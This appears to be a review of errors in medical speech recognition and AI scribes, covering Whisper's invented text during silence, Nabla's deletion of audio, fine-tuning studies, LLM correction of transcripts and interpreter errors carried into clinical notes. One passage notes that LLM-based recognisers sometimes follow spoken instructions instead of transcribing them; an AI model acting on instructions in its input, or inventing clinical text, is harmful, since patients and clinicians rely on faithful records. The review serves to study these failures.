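Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, and another recogniser might fail on different ones. Mei and colleagues, whose comparison did not start from Whisper's failures, also found invented text only in Whisper. Newer recognisers have done worse, as described below.

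### Why silence turns into sentences

Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the text one word or part of a word at a time. Each choice depends on the audio and on the text so far:

P(text | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, audio) × ...

Here w₁ is the first word, w₂ the second, and so on. When speech is clear, the audio almost determines each word. When there is only silence or a humming fan, the audio doesn't make any one word more likely, so the decoder chooses mostly by which words usually follow the ones already written. After "I took", the next word is often the name of a medicine. The decoder should stop when the speech stops, but if it continues, it writes fluent sentences because it was trained on fluent text.

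*Thanks for watching* probably comes from video captions in Whisper's training data. Koenecke and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. This is weak evidence because it concerns how OpenAI later used Whisper, not what Whisper was trained on.

Repetition has a similar cause. Once the decoder has produced a phrase, it is more likely to produce it again, and it can get stuck in a loop. Some software also gives the decoder the transcript of the previous stretch of audio as context, so a loop can continue for minutes. Kumar and colleagues suspected that loops or invented text caused Sarvam's high insertion rates in Hindi and Kannada.

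The Language Log post *Psychotic Whisper* points to Whisper's design, which maps sound directly to letters with no separate dictionary to restrict what it can write. The post adds that competing recognisers probably work this way too, so the design alone doesn't explain why Whisper did worse than they did in 2023.

### The wrong language

Whisper uses one network both to transcribe speech in many languages and to translate it into English. The decoder needs a language and a task before it produces the first word. If the user doesn't set the language, the software predicts it from the start of the recording, which may be the doctor's greeting in English.

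Setting the language does not always help. Koenecke and colleagues set it to English and still received some transcripts in other languages, which they left out of their count. One, in Ukrainian, correctly recorded what the speaker had said. Another was a repeated Chinese phrase followed by the Chinese for "thanks for watching".

Whisper can fail in stranger ways in low-resource languages. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports that, for one recording in Bambara, a West African language, one version of Whisper produced a long row of sixes and a larger version produced text in Arabic script. Both errors are easy to spot. Errors in Kazakh are more worrying, because a transcript can be largely wrong and still contain real words. In *Lost in Speech* (2026), Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 7.3% in English, 9.1% in Russian and 64.3%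 in Kazakh, all on computer-generated speech. A different recogniser, fine-tuned for Kazakh, lowered the Kazakh rate to 34.0%.

Sometimes the error is a single word. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a voice system for patients, gives the example of the Spanish *sí* ("yes") transcribed as the letter "C" or the English word "see". If the question was whether the patient is still taking a blood thinner, the patient's "yes" is missing from the transcript. The developers address this by identifying the language throughout the call and switching recognisers when the patient switches languages.

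Newer recognisers built on large language models have further problems. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unrequested translation, endless repetition, the loss of long stretches of speech, and following spoken instructions instead of transcribing them. If a patient says "tell me what this tablet is for", the transcript might contain an answer rather than the patient's words. Unrequested translation matters even in a system that will translate anyway. If a Spanish speaker's words are transcribed in English, a bilingual reviewer has no Spanish text to compare with the English, so a mistranslated symptom can pass for something the patient said.

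### Nabla and the deleted recordings

In October 2024, the Associated Press published an investigation of Whisper's use in hospitals. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a Whisper-based scribe from Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". (Schellmann is also one of the researchers behind *Careless Whisper*, so the two are not independent.)

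Engineers and researchers interviewed for the story gave much higher rates than 1.4%. One found invented text in eight of ten transcripts of public meetings, and another in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. The difference is partly due to length, since a meeting is much longer than a sentence. If each ten-second segment had a 1.4% chance of containing invented text, independently of the others, a 15-minute consultation would have about a 72% chance of containing some. This rough calculation uses the rate for the 2023 version and doesn't apply to Nabla's modified model. Burke and Schellmann reported no case of invented text injuring a patient, but they noted that confidentiality makes the effects hard to trace.

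Nabla's tool erased the original audio for what its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". If a transcript contains "I took antibiotics", a later reader cannot tell whether the patient said it, the recogniser mistook other words for it or the decoder invented it. A hospital also cannot measure how often its scribe invents text, because that requires comparing transcripts with the recordings.

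Raison and Humeau, in *How Nabla uses Whisper*, replied that keeping every recording by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. The concern is real, because a recording captures a patient's voice and everything said in the room, including much that would never enter the medical record. Burke and Schellmann describe a California legislator who refused to let her child's doctor share such audio with technology companies. Nabla lets clinicians store the audio of a particular visit if their employer allows it and the patient consents.

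Raison and Humeau also described several of Nabla's safeguards. The company had trained its own model, based on Whisper, on 7,000 hours of medical conversation. Its software splits each draft note into facts, and a language model checks each one against the transcript and what is known about the patient. This can catch statements added when the note is written, but it can't reliably catch those added by the recogniser, because they are already in the transcript and will count as support.

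The remaining check is the clinician's review of the note soon after the visit. Raison and Humeau say that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue in 9 million visits. But users can report only what they notice, and the doctor's memory of the visit is least useful when the patient spoke another language. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Nabla launches 31 new languages for AI note-taking assistant*, the transcript can be in the patient's language while the note is in English. If the transcript is in Vietnamese, a doctor who doesn't read Vietnamese can review only the English note.

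Nabla (2024) ran its model on the 187 segments from *Careless Whisper*, had reviewers check the output by hand three times, and reported no invented text. But the updated Whisper was already failing on only 12 of those segments by December 2023. All 187 are also short stretches of English, so the result gives little evidence of how Nabla's model would perform during a long visit in Vietnamese.

As of November 2026, Nabla still stored no audio by default, and it kept notes for 14 days. Its website listed Microsoft's Azure as a supplier of speech-to-text without naming the model. In an earlier account, *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters*, Stern and Humeau explain that Azure produced the live transcript and Nabla's model then corrected it, so Nabla may still use its Whisper-based model. MedOne Systems' *IRM Requirements* (2026), a summary of Nabla's documentation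 from November 2025, mentions weekly audits that average 5% "risk findings", with hallucination among the categories, but doesn't specify 5% of what.

Whisper is also used without extra training on medical data. *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, a proof-of-concept study with simulated consultations, used the standard large-v3 version for both dictation and recordings of whole visits. Other recognisers were trained on Whisper's transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that Whisper's defects can spread to them. But one such model, Distil-Whisper, is less prone than Whisper to inventing text in long recordings, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025).

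### Catching invented text

The simplest defence is to remove silence before the audio reaches the recogniser. *Why Whisper invents words during silence, and how to stop it* (Popular AI, 2026) recommends using a separate program to detect speech and discard everything else. A strict detector can also discard a quiet voice. If loops persist, Popular AI suggests no longer passing earlier text forward as context.

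Another approach changes the recogniser itself. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes patterns in the encoder's internal activity that accompany invented text. Adjusting these patterns during transcription reduced the share of non-speech clips for which Whisper large-v3 produced text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy.

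These percentages depend heavily on the choice of clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same large-v3 model, unmodified, produced text for only 40.3% of inputs. The clips may also differ from audio recorded in a clinic. Of the 1,810 clips in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 600 are music and only 42 are the background sound of a quiet room, which is what a recogniser receives when a patient pauses.

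Recent tests show that recognisers besides Whisper also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which concerns whispered speech and not OpenAI's product, four other recognisers wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise recordings, and the researchers' own model did so for 4.5%. For *HALAS* (2026), people marked the errors that several modern recognisers made on difficult audio. Every model invented text, at rates from 21.4% to 43.8%, while loops appeared in about 1.1% of cases. Some of the invented text was in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%.

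*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of the phrases that Whisper most often invents, so that software can find and delete them. This method suits the inventions in *HALAS*, which were concentrated in a few common phrases. It should work well for "thanks for watching". Deleting "thank you" is riskier because patients do say it, and the list would miss a rare invention such as the antibiotics.

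Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, looked for invented text in Whisper's transcripts of real speech, using human annotations. Detectors that examined only the text did worse when they had no correct transcript for comparison, and a clinic never has one. Without one, reading the decoder's internal states worked better than examining the text alone, and combining the two worked best. Such a detector can run during the visit, before anyone deletes the audio, and a flagged sentence could prompt the doctor to ask the patient again.

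## MultiMed and other attempts to improve recognition of medical speech

General recognisers are trained mostly on everyday speech, which rarely includes words such as "bloating" or "catheter". Developers therefore often train a general model further on medical recordings, which is called fine-tuning. Others leave the recogniser unchanged and use a language model to correct its transcripts.

### How fine-tuning works

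The developer starts with a model such as Whisper, which had already learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, and gives it a short medical clip with a correct transcript. At each word, the model assigns a probability to everything it could write next. The training program looks up the probability of the right word and computes a penalty:

penalty = −log P(right word | audio, words so far)

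If a patient says "stomach pain and bloating" and the model gives "bloating" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3, compared with 0.2 at a probability of 0.8. The program slightly changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over many clips.

Every few hundred training steps, the developer measures the error rate on a separate set of clips. When that rate stops falling, the model has probably begun to memorise its training clips, and the developer ends the training. The published error rate comes from a third set, ideally with new speakers.

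Developers can also freeze part of the model. With Whisper, they often leave the encoder unchanged and train only the decoder, which produces the text.

### MultiMed

*MultiMed* (Le-Duc, Phan and colleagues, 2024) released about 150 hours of transcribed medical speech from professional medical channels on YouTube. The speech is in Vietnamese, English, German, French and Mandarin Chinese, with nearly three quarters of it in English. The recordings include lectures, documentaries, podcasts and news, and much of the speech is people explaining medicine to an audience, although the paper describes the data as real conversation.

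MultiMed fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper, from Tiny to Medium. The table gives test results for the Small model, the only size trained on all five languages together. The figures are word error rates, except for Chinese, which has character error rates because written Chinese has no spaces between words.

| Language | Hours | One language, whole model | Five languages, whole model | One language, decoder only |
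|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108.7 | 23.3% | 16.6% | 20.5% |
| Vietnamese | 15.8 | 30.3% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| German | 10.7 | 24.6% | 22.9% | 19.9% |
| French | 6.8 | 42.9% | 37.3% | 33.0% |
| Chinese | 6.2 | 39.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% |

Le-Duc and colleagues conclude that training on several languages works better than training on one. When they trained the whole model, this was true except in Chinese and, for practical purposes, Vietnamese. But training only the decoder on a single language worked better than either whole-model approach in every language except English. They do not report results for training only the decoder on all five languages, so readers can't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of the training method.

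The errors found by hand include "lung cancer" transcribed as "long cancer", "4 to 5" as "45" and "high BMI" as "high BMW". A doctor would recognise "BMW" as an error but could mistake "45" for a dose. The Chinese examples include *méi*, meaning "not", which sounds the same as a word for mould. If the recogniser chooses the wrong character, the transcript loses the negation.

Some of the measured errors are faults in the reference transcripts. Annotators worked on long recordings, which the team then cut into short clips, and the cuts could be off by up to a second. A word at the edge of a clip may therefore be missing from its transcript, in which case recognising the word correctly counts as an error.

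### Later results

A year later, Le-Duc, Tran and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper Small on the same collection again for *MultiMed-ST*, but did not reproduce the advantage of training on several languages. This time, single-language training worked better in every language except German. The five-language model had an error rate of 40.9% in English, compared with 16.6% in the first study. Such a large gap between two versions of the same experiment suggests that the training settings or the scoring mattered more than the number of languages.

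*MultiMed-ST* also measured how recognition errors affect translation. The language model Llama 3.1 translated French into English with a BLEU score of 50.2 from accurate transcripts and 30.2 from a speech recogniser's transcripts. BLEU rates a translation out of 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

Much larger private collections now exist. *MedASR* (Wu, Variani and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Google model fine-tuned on more than 4,500 hours of doctors' dictation, all in English. On dictation in family medicine, the model had a word error rate of 5.8%, compared with 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32.5% for Whisper large-v3. Those test recordings came from the same private collection as the training data, though from different speakers. On a public set of dictations, its lead over Gemini was much smaller, with error rates of 5.2% and 5.9%.

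Dictation also differs from a consultation because one trained person speaks in complete phrases for a machine to write down. Behling ran MedASR on the doctors' side of 57 mock British consultations (PriMock57). It got 42.8% of the words wrong, compared with 19.1% for a small English version of Whisper. On medical terms alone, the two were about equal, at 24.5% and 23.4%. On accented English with many drug names, MedASR was clearly better, getting 18.6% of medical terms wrong compared with Whisper's 30.8%. MedASR had evidently learned drug names in training but not conversation, and recording a patient's history requires both.

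### Where fine-tuning changes the model

Kahali, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis*, examined Whisper layer by layer before and after fine-tuning. Their English data were short spoken phrases about symptoms, with 997 training clips from 23 speakers. The German data came from operations at a hospital in Erlangen to place a port under the skin for giving drugs. They included only 86 training clips, all from one speaker.

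Fine-tuning on English cut Whisper Medium's English error rate from 16.8% to 7.7%. Before fine-tuning, Whisper Small transcribed "stomach pain and bloating" as "stomach pain and rotting", and "could I have a concussion" as "could I have a competition". A version fine-tuned on English, then on both English and German, transcribed these phrases correctly. The lowest error rate in German was still 45.0%. Without fine-tuning on German, Whisper Small transcribed a remark about the prostate as one about a *Brotzeit*, a Bavarian snack.

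Part of the improvement may come from models learning the transcripts' capitalization and punctuation, since Kahali and colleagues counted differences in these as errors. The test sets were also small, with 104 English clips from three speakers and 38 German clips. Training on both languages at once improved Whisper Small's results in both but made Whisper Medium's slightly worse, so this study doesn't settle the dispute between the two MultiMed papers either.

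For the internal analysis, Kahali and colleagues used Whisper Small, whose encoder has twelve layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes them to the next. Earlier research on other speech models found that lower layers mostly represent sound and higher ones more abstract features of language. They played 100 English clips to each version of the model and compared the output of every layer across versions. English medical training changed the upper layers most, from about the eighth to the twelfth. Further training on German changed little.

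They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from each layer. One probe distinguished medical English from audiobook recordings almost perfectly at every layer. It did so before the medical training too, so it can't be detecting what that training added. The two sets of recordings differ in speakers, microphones and background noise, and the probe could be using any of these differences.

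Another probe was used to predict which clips the model would transcribe badly. Its best score fell from 0.72 before fine-tuning to 0.62 after English training and 0.56 after German was added, where 0.5 is roughly chance. Fine-tuning left fewer errors, but they were harder to predict from the encoder, so a simple detector of this kind would be less useful for flagging a fine-tuned model's mistakes.

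None of this shows which layers hold medical knowledge. The comparison shows where training altered the encoder, which may not be where the model stores the word "concussion", and Kahali and colleagues did not analyse the decoder. The MultiMed experiments give a reason to do so. When Le-Duc and colleagues trained the top three encoder layers along with the decoder, Whisper Small did worse in all five languages than when they froze the whole encoder. If medical vocabulary depended mainly on the upper encoder, training those layers should have helped. A more direct test would be to swap individual layers between the original and the fine-tuned model and check which swaps bring back "rotting".

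### Language models as proofreaders

*The Multicultural Medical Assistant* tested ways to correct transcripts after speech recognition, using 191 simulated consultations in English: 25 from Nigeria, 57 from the United Kingdom (the PriMock57 set) and 109 from the United States. Six speech recognisers transcribed the consultations. Language models then added punctuation, identified who was speaking and corrected the text ten lines at a time, without using the audio.

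Before correction, the average word error rate was 17.2% for the Nigerian consultations, 13.4% for the British and 8.7% for the American. The gap was wider for medical terms, with error rates of 23.8%, 10.1% and 4.5%. The table shows word error rates before and after correction by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that was also one of the recognisers.

| Recogniser | Nigeria | United Kingdom | United States |
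|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 27.4% → 23.9% | 18.4% → 12.2% | 14.3% → 8.5% |
| NVIDIA Canary | 24.2% → 21.0% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 9.8% |
| Soniox | 17.5% → 16.3% | 12.1% → 11.7% | 8.1% → 8.3% |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 14.2% → 18.2% | 10.0% → 12.1% | 6.3% → 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% → 12.9% | 9.3% → 10.4% | 6.2% → 9.8% |

Correction helped the weakest recognisers and harmed the strongest. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a recogniser gets a share *e* of the words wrong, and the corrector repairs a share *f* of those but spoils a share *b* of the words that were right. Leaving added words aside, the new error rate is

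e(1 − f) + (1 − e)b

If the corrector repairs 30% of the wrong words and spoils 5% of the right ones, an error rate of 24% falls to about 21%, but one of 10% rises to 11.5%. The better the transcript, the more correct words there are to spoil. (These values of *f* and *b* are only illustrations.)

The language models were good at correcting near-misses in spelling. They changed "fexifenadine", which doesn't exist, to the allergy drug fexofenadine. Most substituted medical terms differed from the right one by fewer than five characters, and the models fixed about two thirds of those. They struggled when the recogniser had confused metformin, a diabetes drug, with warfarin, a blood thinner. Both are real drugs that many people take for years, so the mistake is hard to spot from the text.

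The paper gives no example of a language model overwriting a correct drug name, but its counts show that correction can introduce related errors. When Gemini corrected Canary's transcripts, wrong substitutions of medications fell by 44, but insertions of medications that nobody had mentioned rose by 12. An overall score can hide such errors. In Whisper's transcripts of the Nigerian consultations, correction by Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered the word error rate from 19.3% to 18.3%, while the error rate for medical terms rose from 19.5% to 20.0%. The rise is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of improvement in the medical terms, which matter most.

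A corrector that sees only text will favour what patients usually say. Even if the recogniser correctly transcribes "ampicillin", a language model might change it to the more common "amoxicillin". A hospital could limit the damage by keeping the original transcript and showing the clinician each change to a drug name, number or negation. Choosing a more accurate recogniser might be a better use of effort. In all three countries, Gemini's uncorrected transcripts had fewer errors than any other system's corrected transcripts.

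### One word in two scripts

Scoring can count a correct transcript as wrong when a word can be written in two scripts. Korean doctors use many English medical terms and may write them in either the Roman alphabet or Hangul, the Korean script. *When Multiple Scripts Matter* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient asking how long to wear a "brace", which can also be written 브레이스, the same sounds in Hangul. The Korean question has five words, so if the reference has one form and the recogniser writes the other, a perfect transcript gets a word error rate of 20%. The Indian psychiatric audit may have had a similar problem with English words in Hindi script.

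Seo and colleagues built a test called MultiClin to measure the effect. They selected 316 of 1,487 published English dialogues between doctors and patients. A language model, GPT-5.2, marked the medical terms, numbers and units, translated the rest into Korean and supplied both spellings of each marked item. Two annotators with nursing backgrounds checked the results. The team then converted the dialogues to audio with a speech synthesiser and added echo, overlapping talk and ventilation noise.

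At each marked item, the scoring program searches the next 50 characters of the recogniser's transcript and uses whichever spelling is closer as the reference. The old scoring had exaggerated every model's errors, most of all those of the best model. When the program accepted both spellings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's word error rate fell from 28.3% to 15.8% and Whisper large-v3's from 36.6% to 27.9%. Qwen3 ASR 0.6B, the smallest model, improved only from 83.1% to 80.1%, because most of its errors were real.

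The choice of script also matters in training. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 with different shares of the marked items in Hangul and scored it with both spellings accepted:

| Share written in Hangul | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54.4% |
| 25% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 48.5% |
| 75% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 17.5% |

They attribute the poor result at 50% to the model's uncertainty about which script to use, which is greatest when the two are equally common. But by that reasoning the 0% version, which always uses Roman letters, should have been as easy to learn as the 100% version, and it did worst. Switching alphabets in the middle of a Korean sentence may be hard in itself. It is safest to conclude only that using Hangul throughout worked best on these synthetic voices, since results may differ with real doctors and patients.

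### Recordings and privacy

Researchers use synthetic voices, actors and YouTube because they can seldom share recordings of real patients. A voice can identify the speaker even without a name attached. Seo and colleagues cite HIPAA, the American health privacy law, as their reason for synthesising their audio. Google released the MedASR model but not the dictation used to train it, and the Erlangen recordings are also closed to outsiders.

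*DocTalkBN* (Saha, Naznin and colleagues, 2026) gets around this problem by using television. It collected 558 hours of Bengali telemedicine programmes that national channels in Bangladesh had broadcast and then posted on YouTube. Viewers phone in with their symptoms and a specialist advises them on air. The callers are real patients speaking without a script, which actors and speech synthesisers cannot provide, and Bengali has few such recordings.

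Only 1,515 of the 11,789 exchanges in Saha and colleagues' collection are calls from patients. In the rest, a presenter questions the doctor. By the paper's counts, patients produced about 5% of the text. The transcripts are a bigger obstacle for speech recognition. They began as YouTube's automatic Bengali subtitles, and although five annotators checked them against the audio, only 36 were bad enough to be revised by hand. A recogniser trained on them would also learn the subtitle program's mistakes. Saha and colleagues used the collection to test language models on written tasks, such as judging how urgently a caller needs care, and left speech recognition to future work.

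Broadcasting doesn't settle the question of consent either. A caller who agreed to be on television five years ago did not necessarily agree to have their voice used to train software. An ethics board approved DocTalkBN, and the team removed names and places from the text, but the callers' voices are still in the audio. Le-Duc and colleagues waived individual consent for MultiMed, relying on Vietnamese law and the American doctrine of fair use. They left out amateur videos in which people might not have known they were being filmed, and cut the rest into shuffled clips of 10 to 30 seconds. These protections are reasonable for a lecturer but weaker for a patient, because a relative might recognise the voice.

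Hospitals can avoid publishing recordings by running and fine-tuning models on their own computers. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (2026) tested models on German history-taking conversations and found that the cloud service AssemblyAI and Voxtral, a model from the French company Mistral, performed best. It recommends Voxtral partly for data security, since a hospital can download the model and run it locally. With patients' consent, the hospital could also fine-tune Voxtral on its own recordings, but outsiders could not then check the result.

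Testing a recogniser takes far less audio than training one. The Indian audit used 162 recordings, while MedASR's training took thousands of hours of audio. A hospital could learn how a product performs on its own wards by asking a hundred or so patients for permission to record them and keeping the audio on its own machines. This would put much less patient privacy at risk than collecting enough audio for training.

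## Interpreter errors in notes written by AI scribes

When an interpreter takes part in a visit, an AI scribe picks up almost everything twice, because the interpreter repeats the patient's Spanish in English and the doctor's English in Spanish. If the interpreter makes a mistake, the scribe has two conflicting versions of one statement and has to write a single note. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested which version ends up in the note. They knew of no earlier study of the question.

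### Twenty planted errors

The researchers scripted five visits in Spanish and English and planted 20 interpreter errors in them, modelled on errors described in earlier studies. The interpreter left something out nine times, changed something seven times and added something four times. Half the errors were in interpreting patients or caregivers and half in interpreting clinicians. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted the parts of patient, clinician and interpreter.

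In August 2025, the team played the recordings to two unnamed commercial scribes. Scribe A explicitly supported Spanish, and scribe B used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two investigators then read the notes and judged whether each error appeared in them. They agreed on 39 of 40 judgments.

| Interpreter errors | Repeated by scribe A | Repeated by scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| In patients' speech (10) | 8 (80%) | 10 (100%) |
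| In clinicians' speech (10) | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) |
| All (20) | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |

The totals for the two scribes differ by a single error, so the study gives no reason to prefer one product. Both scribes show a much larger gap between patients' and clinicians' speech, roughly as expected if they wrote their notes from the English alone. Such a scribe would repeat all ten errors in patients' speech, where the English is the interpreter's, and none of the errors in clinicians' speech, where the English is the original. Scribe B's results fit this pattern for 18 of the 20 errors and scribe A's for 15.

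The percentages don't predict how many errors would reach a real note. The researchers chose which errors to include in the scripts, which averaged four per visit, while Flores and colleagues counted about 33 per visit in real visits.

### The wheeze and the black stools

In one script, a caregiver says that a boy has no fever but coughs at night and wheezes. The interpreter leaves out the wheeze, which could be a sign of asthma. Scribe B's note mentioned only the cough, but scribe A's included "nighttime wheezing". Scribe A almost certainly got this from the Spanish, since nobody mentioned wheezing in English. Scribe A also recorded a yellow crust on a boy's rash that the interpreter had left out. Such a crust can be a sign of a bacterial infection, which a steroid cream alone would not treat.

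When an AI scribe records a symptom that the interpreter left out, it helps only if the doctor believes it. A doctor who heard nothing about wheezing during the visit might ask the caregiver, or might delete the word because AI scribes are known to add things nobody said.

In another script, the clinician asks in English about black stools or bright-red blood in the stool. The interpreter asks only about the bright-red blood, and the patient says no. Both notes recorded that the patient denied black stools as well as bright-red blood. Black stools can mean bleeding in the stomach, so a patient with a bleeding ulcer could answer truthfully and still have a record that seems to rule out bleeding. The clinician is unlikely to catch the error when reviewing the note, because they asked about black stools and heard a "no".

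Rabotin and colleagues counted this as a repeated error, because the interpreter's omission led to a false denial. But neither scribe repeated what the interpreter said. A note based on the interpreter's question would have mentioned only bright-red blood and been correct. The scribes seem to have paired the doctor's English question with the patient's answer to the interpreter's incomplete version.

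In another similar case, a patient said that he didn't hear well and sometimes had ringing in his right ear, but the interpreter passed on only the ringing. Scribe A's note recorded the ringing and added "no other hearing problems", contradicting what the patient had said. Scribe B's note also left out the hearing loss but added no such denial.

If these false denials are not counted as repetition, scribe A loses both cases and its total falls from 11 errors to 9 (45%), while scribe B loses only the black stools and falls from 12 to 11 (55%). Scribe A's rate for omissions alone drops more sharply, from 67% to 44%, because there were only nine omissions. The notes are just as dangerous under either count, since a false denial may mislead the next doctor more than a missing symptom would.

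### A correct record of a dose the patient never heard

In one script, the clinician tells a patient to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter says every four hours. Both notes recorded six, so the study counted this as an error the scribes had not repeated.

An extra-strength tablet contains 500 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Two tablets every six hours come to 4 grams a day, the usual maximum for an adult. Two every four hours come to 6 grams, enough to risk liver damage if the patient keeps taking that much. The doctor will approve the note because it matches what the doctor said. If the patient later returns with liver damage, it will look from the record as if they ignored the instructions.

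The same thing happened with a steroid cream. The clinician said not to use it for more than ten days, but the interpreter left out the limit. Long use of a strong steroid cream can thin the skin. Scribe B's note included the limit and scribe A's did not. Scribe B did better by the study's measure, but scribe A's note is closer to what the patient was told. A pharmacist who reads scribe A's note might notice the missing limit and ask about it, whereas scribe B's note gives readers no reason to check what the patient was told.

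The low rates for clinicians' speech are therefore less reassuring than they look. Scribe A repeated three of those ten errors and scribe B two, but the patient would have heard all ten. A note can accurately record the doctor's advice and still give no sign of a misunderstanding, which becomes harder to detect the more closely the scribe follows the doctor's English.

A scribe that handles both languages could compare each statement with the interpreter's version and warn the doctor of a mismatch while the patient is still in the room. Rabotin and colleagues describe no such feature in either product. Without one, the doctor can ask the patient to repeat the dose back. A patient who heard "every four hours" will say so, and unless the interpreter makes a second mistake, the doctor will hear the wrong number in English.

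### Why the notes follow the doctor

Rabotin and colleagues suggest that the scribes may handle English better because developers train most speech and language models mainly on English. They also suggest that the models may give the most weight to the clinician, less to the interpreter and the least to the patient. They couldn't test these explanations separately, because the clinician always spoke English and the patient always spoke Spanish. A test with a Spanish-speaking clinician and an English-speaking patient would separate them. In an earlier abstract, Rabotin and colleagues had suggested a "possible bias toward English-language speech", but in the published one they say only that the patterns varied with the speaker's role and the type of error.

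The order of the two versions is a less likely cause. The interpreter always speaks second, so a scribe that treated the later version as a correction would also have repeated the interpreter's errors in translating clinicians' speech, and the scribes mostly didn't. A strict English-only rule also can't explain scribe A's notes, because scribe A recovered the wheeze and the yellow crust. Sound quality, the medical context and each company's own software could also contribute.

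Because the researchers saw only the finished notes, they could not tell which step failed. When scribe B left out the wheeze, the recogniser may have failed to transcribe the Spanish, so the language model never received the word. Or the transcript may have contained both versions, and the language model used the interpreter's. The first fault calls for a better Spanish recogniser. The second might need only a change to the language model's instructions, such as telling it to use the patient's own words when the two versions disagree. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, proposes an audit that would distinguish the two faults by checking, in order, the word error rate for each language, whether the software assigned each statement to the right speaker, and what the note left out.

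Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, tested the note-writing step alone by giving eight note generators transcripts with deliberate errors. The generators recovered from 38.6% of the errors because the correct information came up elsewhere in the conversation. Substitutions, such as a flipped negation or a medical word replaced by a similar-sounding one, were more likely to reach the note when nothing else in the conversation corrected them. Nearly everything in an interpreted visit is said twice, which should give a scribe many chances to recover from such errors, but only if it can use both languages.

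Some of the losses may not be due to the interpreter, because scribes also leave things out of notes on ordinary visits. Medical Economics (2026) describes an evaluation in which physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes they reviewed, although 94.7% of 356 sampled notes had no significant error. Scribe A might have dropped the ten-day limit on the steroid cream even if the interpreter had translated it. Rabotin and colleagues report no comparison with recordings in which the interpreter made no mistakes, which would have shown how often scribes omit correctly translated information.

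### When the recogniser drops a language

Tests of code-switched speech show that recognition alone can remove what someone said in a second language. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a test of everyday African speech, includes a Swahili speaker who uses the English phrase "plaster work". One system left the phrase out every time and produced a sentence entirely in Swahili. In English–Yoruba speech, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that models that generate text freely often translated or summarised instead of transcribing.

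Medical conversations show similar faults. *Ambient AI Documentation in Mixed-Language Encounters*, a preprint from May 2026, tested one scribe on 24 re-enacted primary care visits in which the speakers switched languages. The median error rate was 4% in the Spanish–English visits and 9% in the Mandarin–English visits, though the rate reached 67% in some of the Mandarin–English ones. The scribe usually detected the switches, but in the Mandarin–English transcripts it often omitted words when the language changed. It also sometimes translated speech that it should have transcribed. The low Spanish–English median makes it less likely that a modern scribe can't transcribe Spanish at all, but Rabotin and colleagues used different recordings and may have tested different products.

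Some developers try to keep both languages for as long as possible. Note Buddy, which Singapore General Hospital built for its own clinics, labels the speaker and language of every word. It then gives the mixed-language transcript to GPT-4o without translating it first, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. This avoids the risk that a separate translation step drops a symptom before the transcript reaches the note-writing model. But scribe B also used GPT-4o and repeated every interpreter error in patients' speech, so the choice of language model alone does not prevent these errors.

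*A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* reports accurate and thorough notes from a real clinic, along with favourable comments from physicians. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that clinicians in an American medical group found that visits in languages other than English seemed to produce more errors and notes that needed extensive editing. The two studies involved different products and different kinds of visits. A scribe built for doctors and patients who share two languages doesn't have to handle both a patient's words and an interpreter's version of them.

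### Scribes in India

Indian companies already sell scribes for consultations that mix several languages. In *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026) concluded that hospitals have no independent way to find out how accurate these scribes are. They did not measure the scribes' accuracy themselves.

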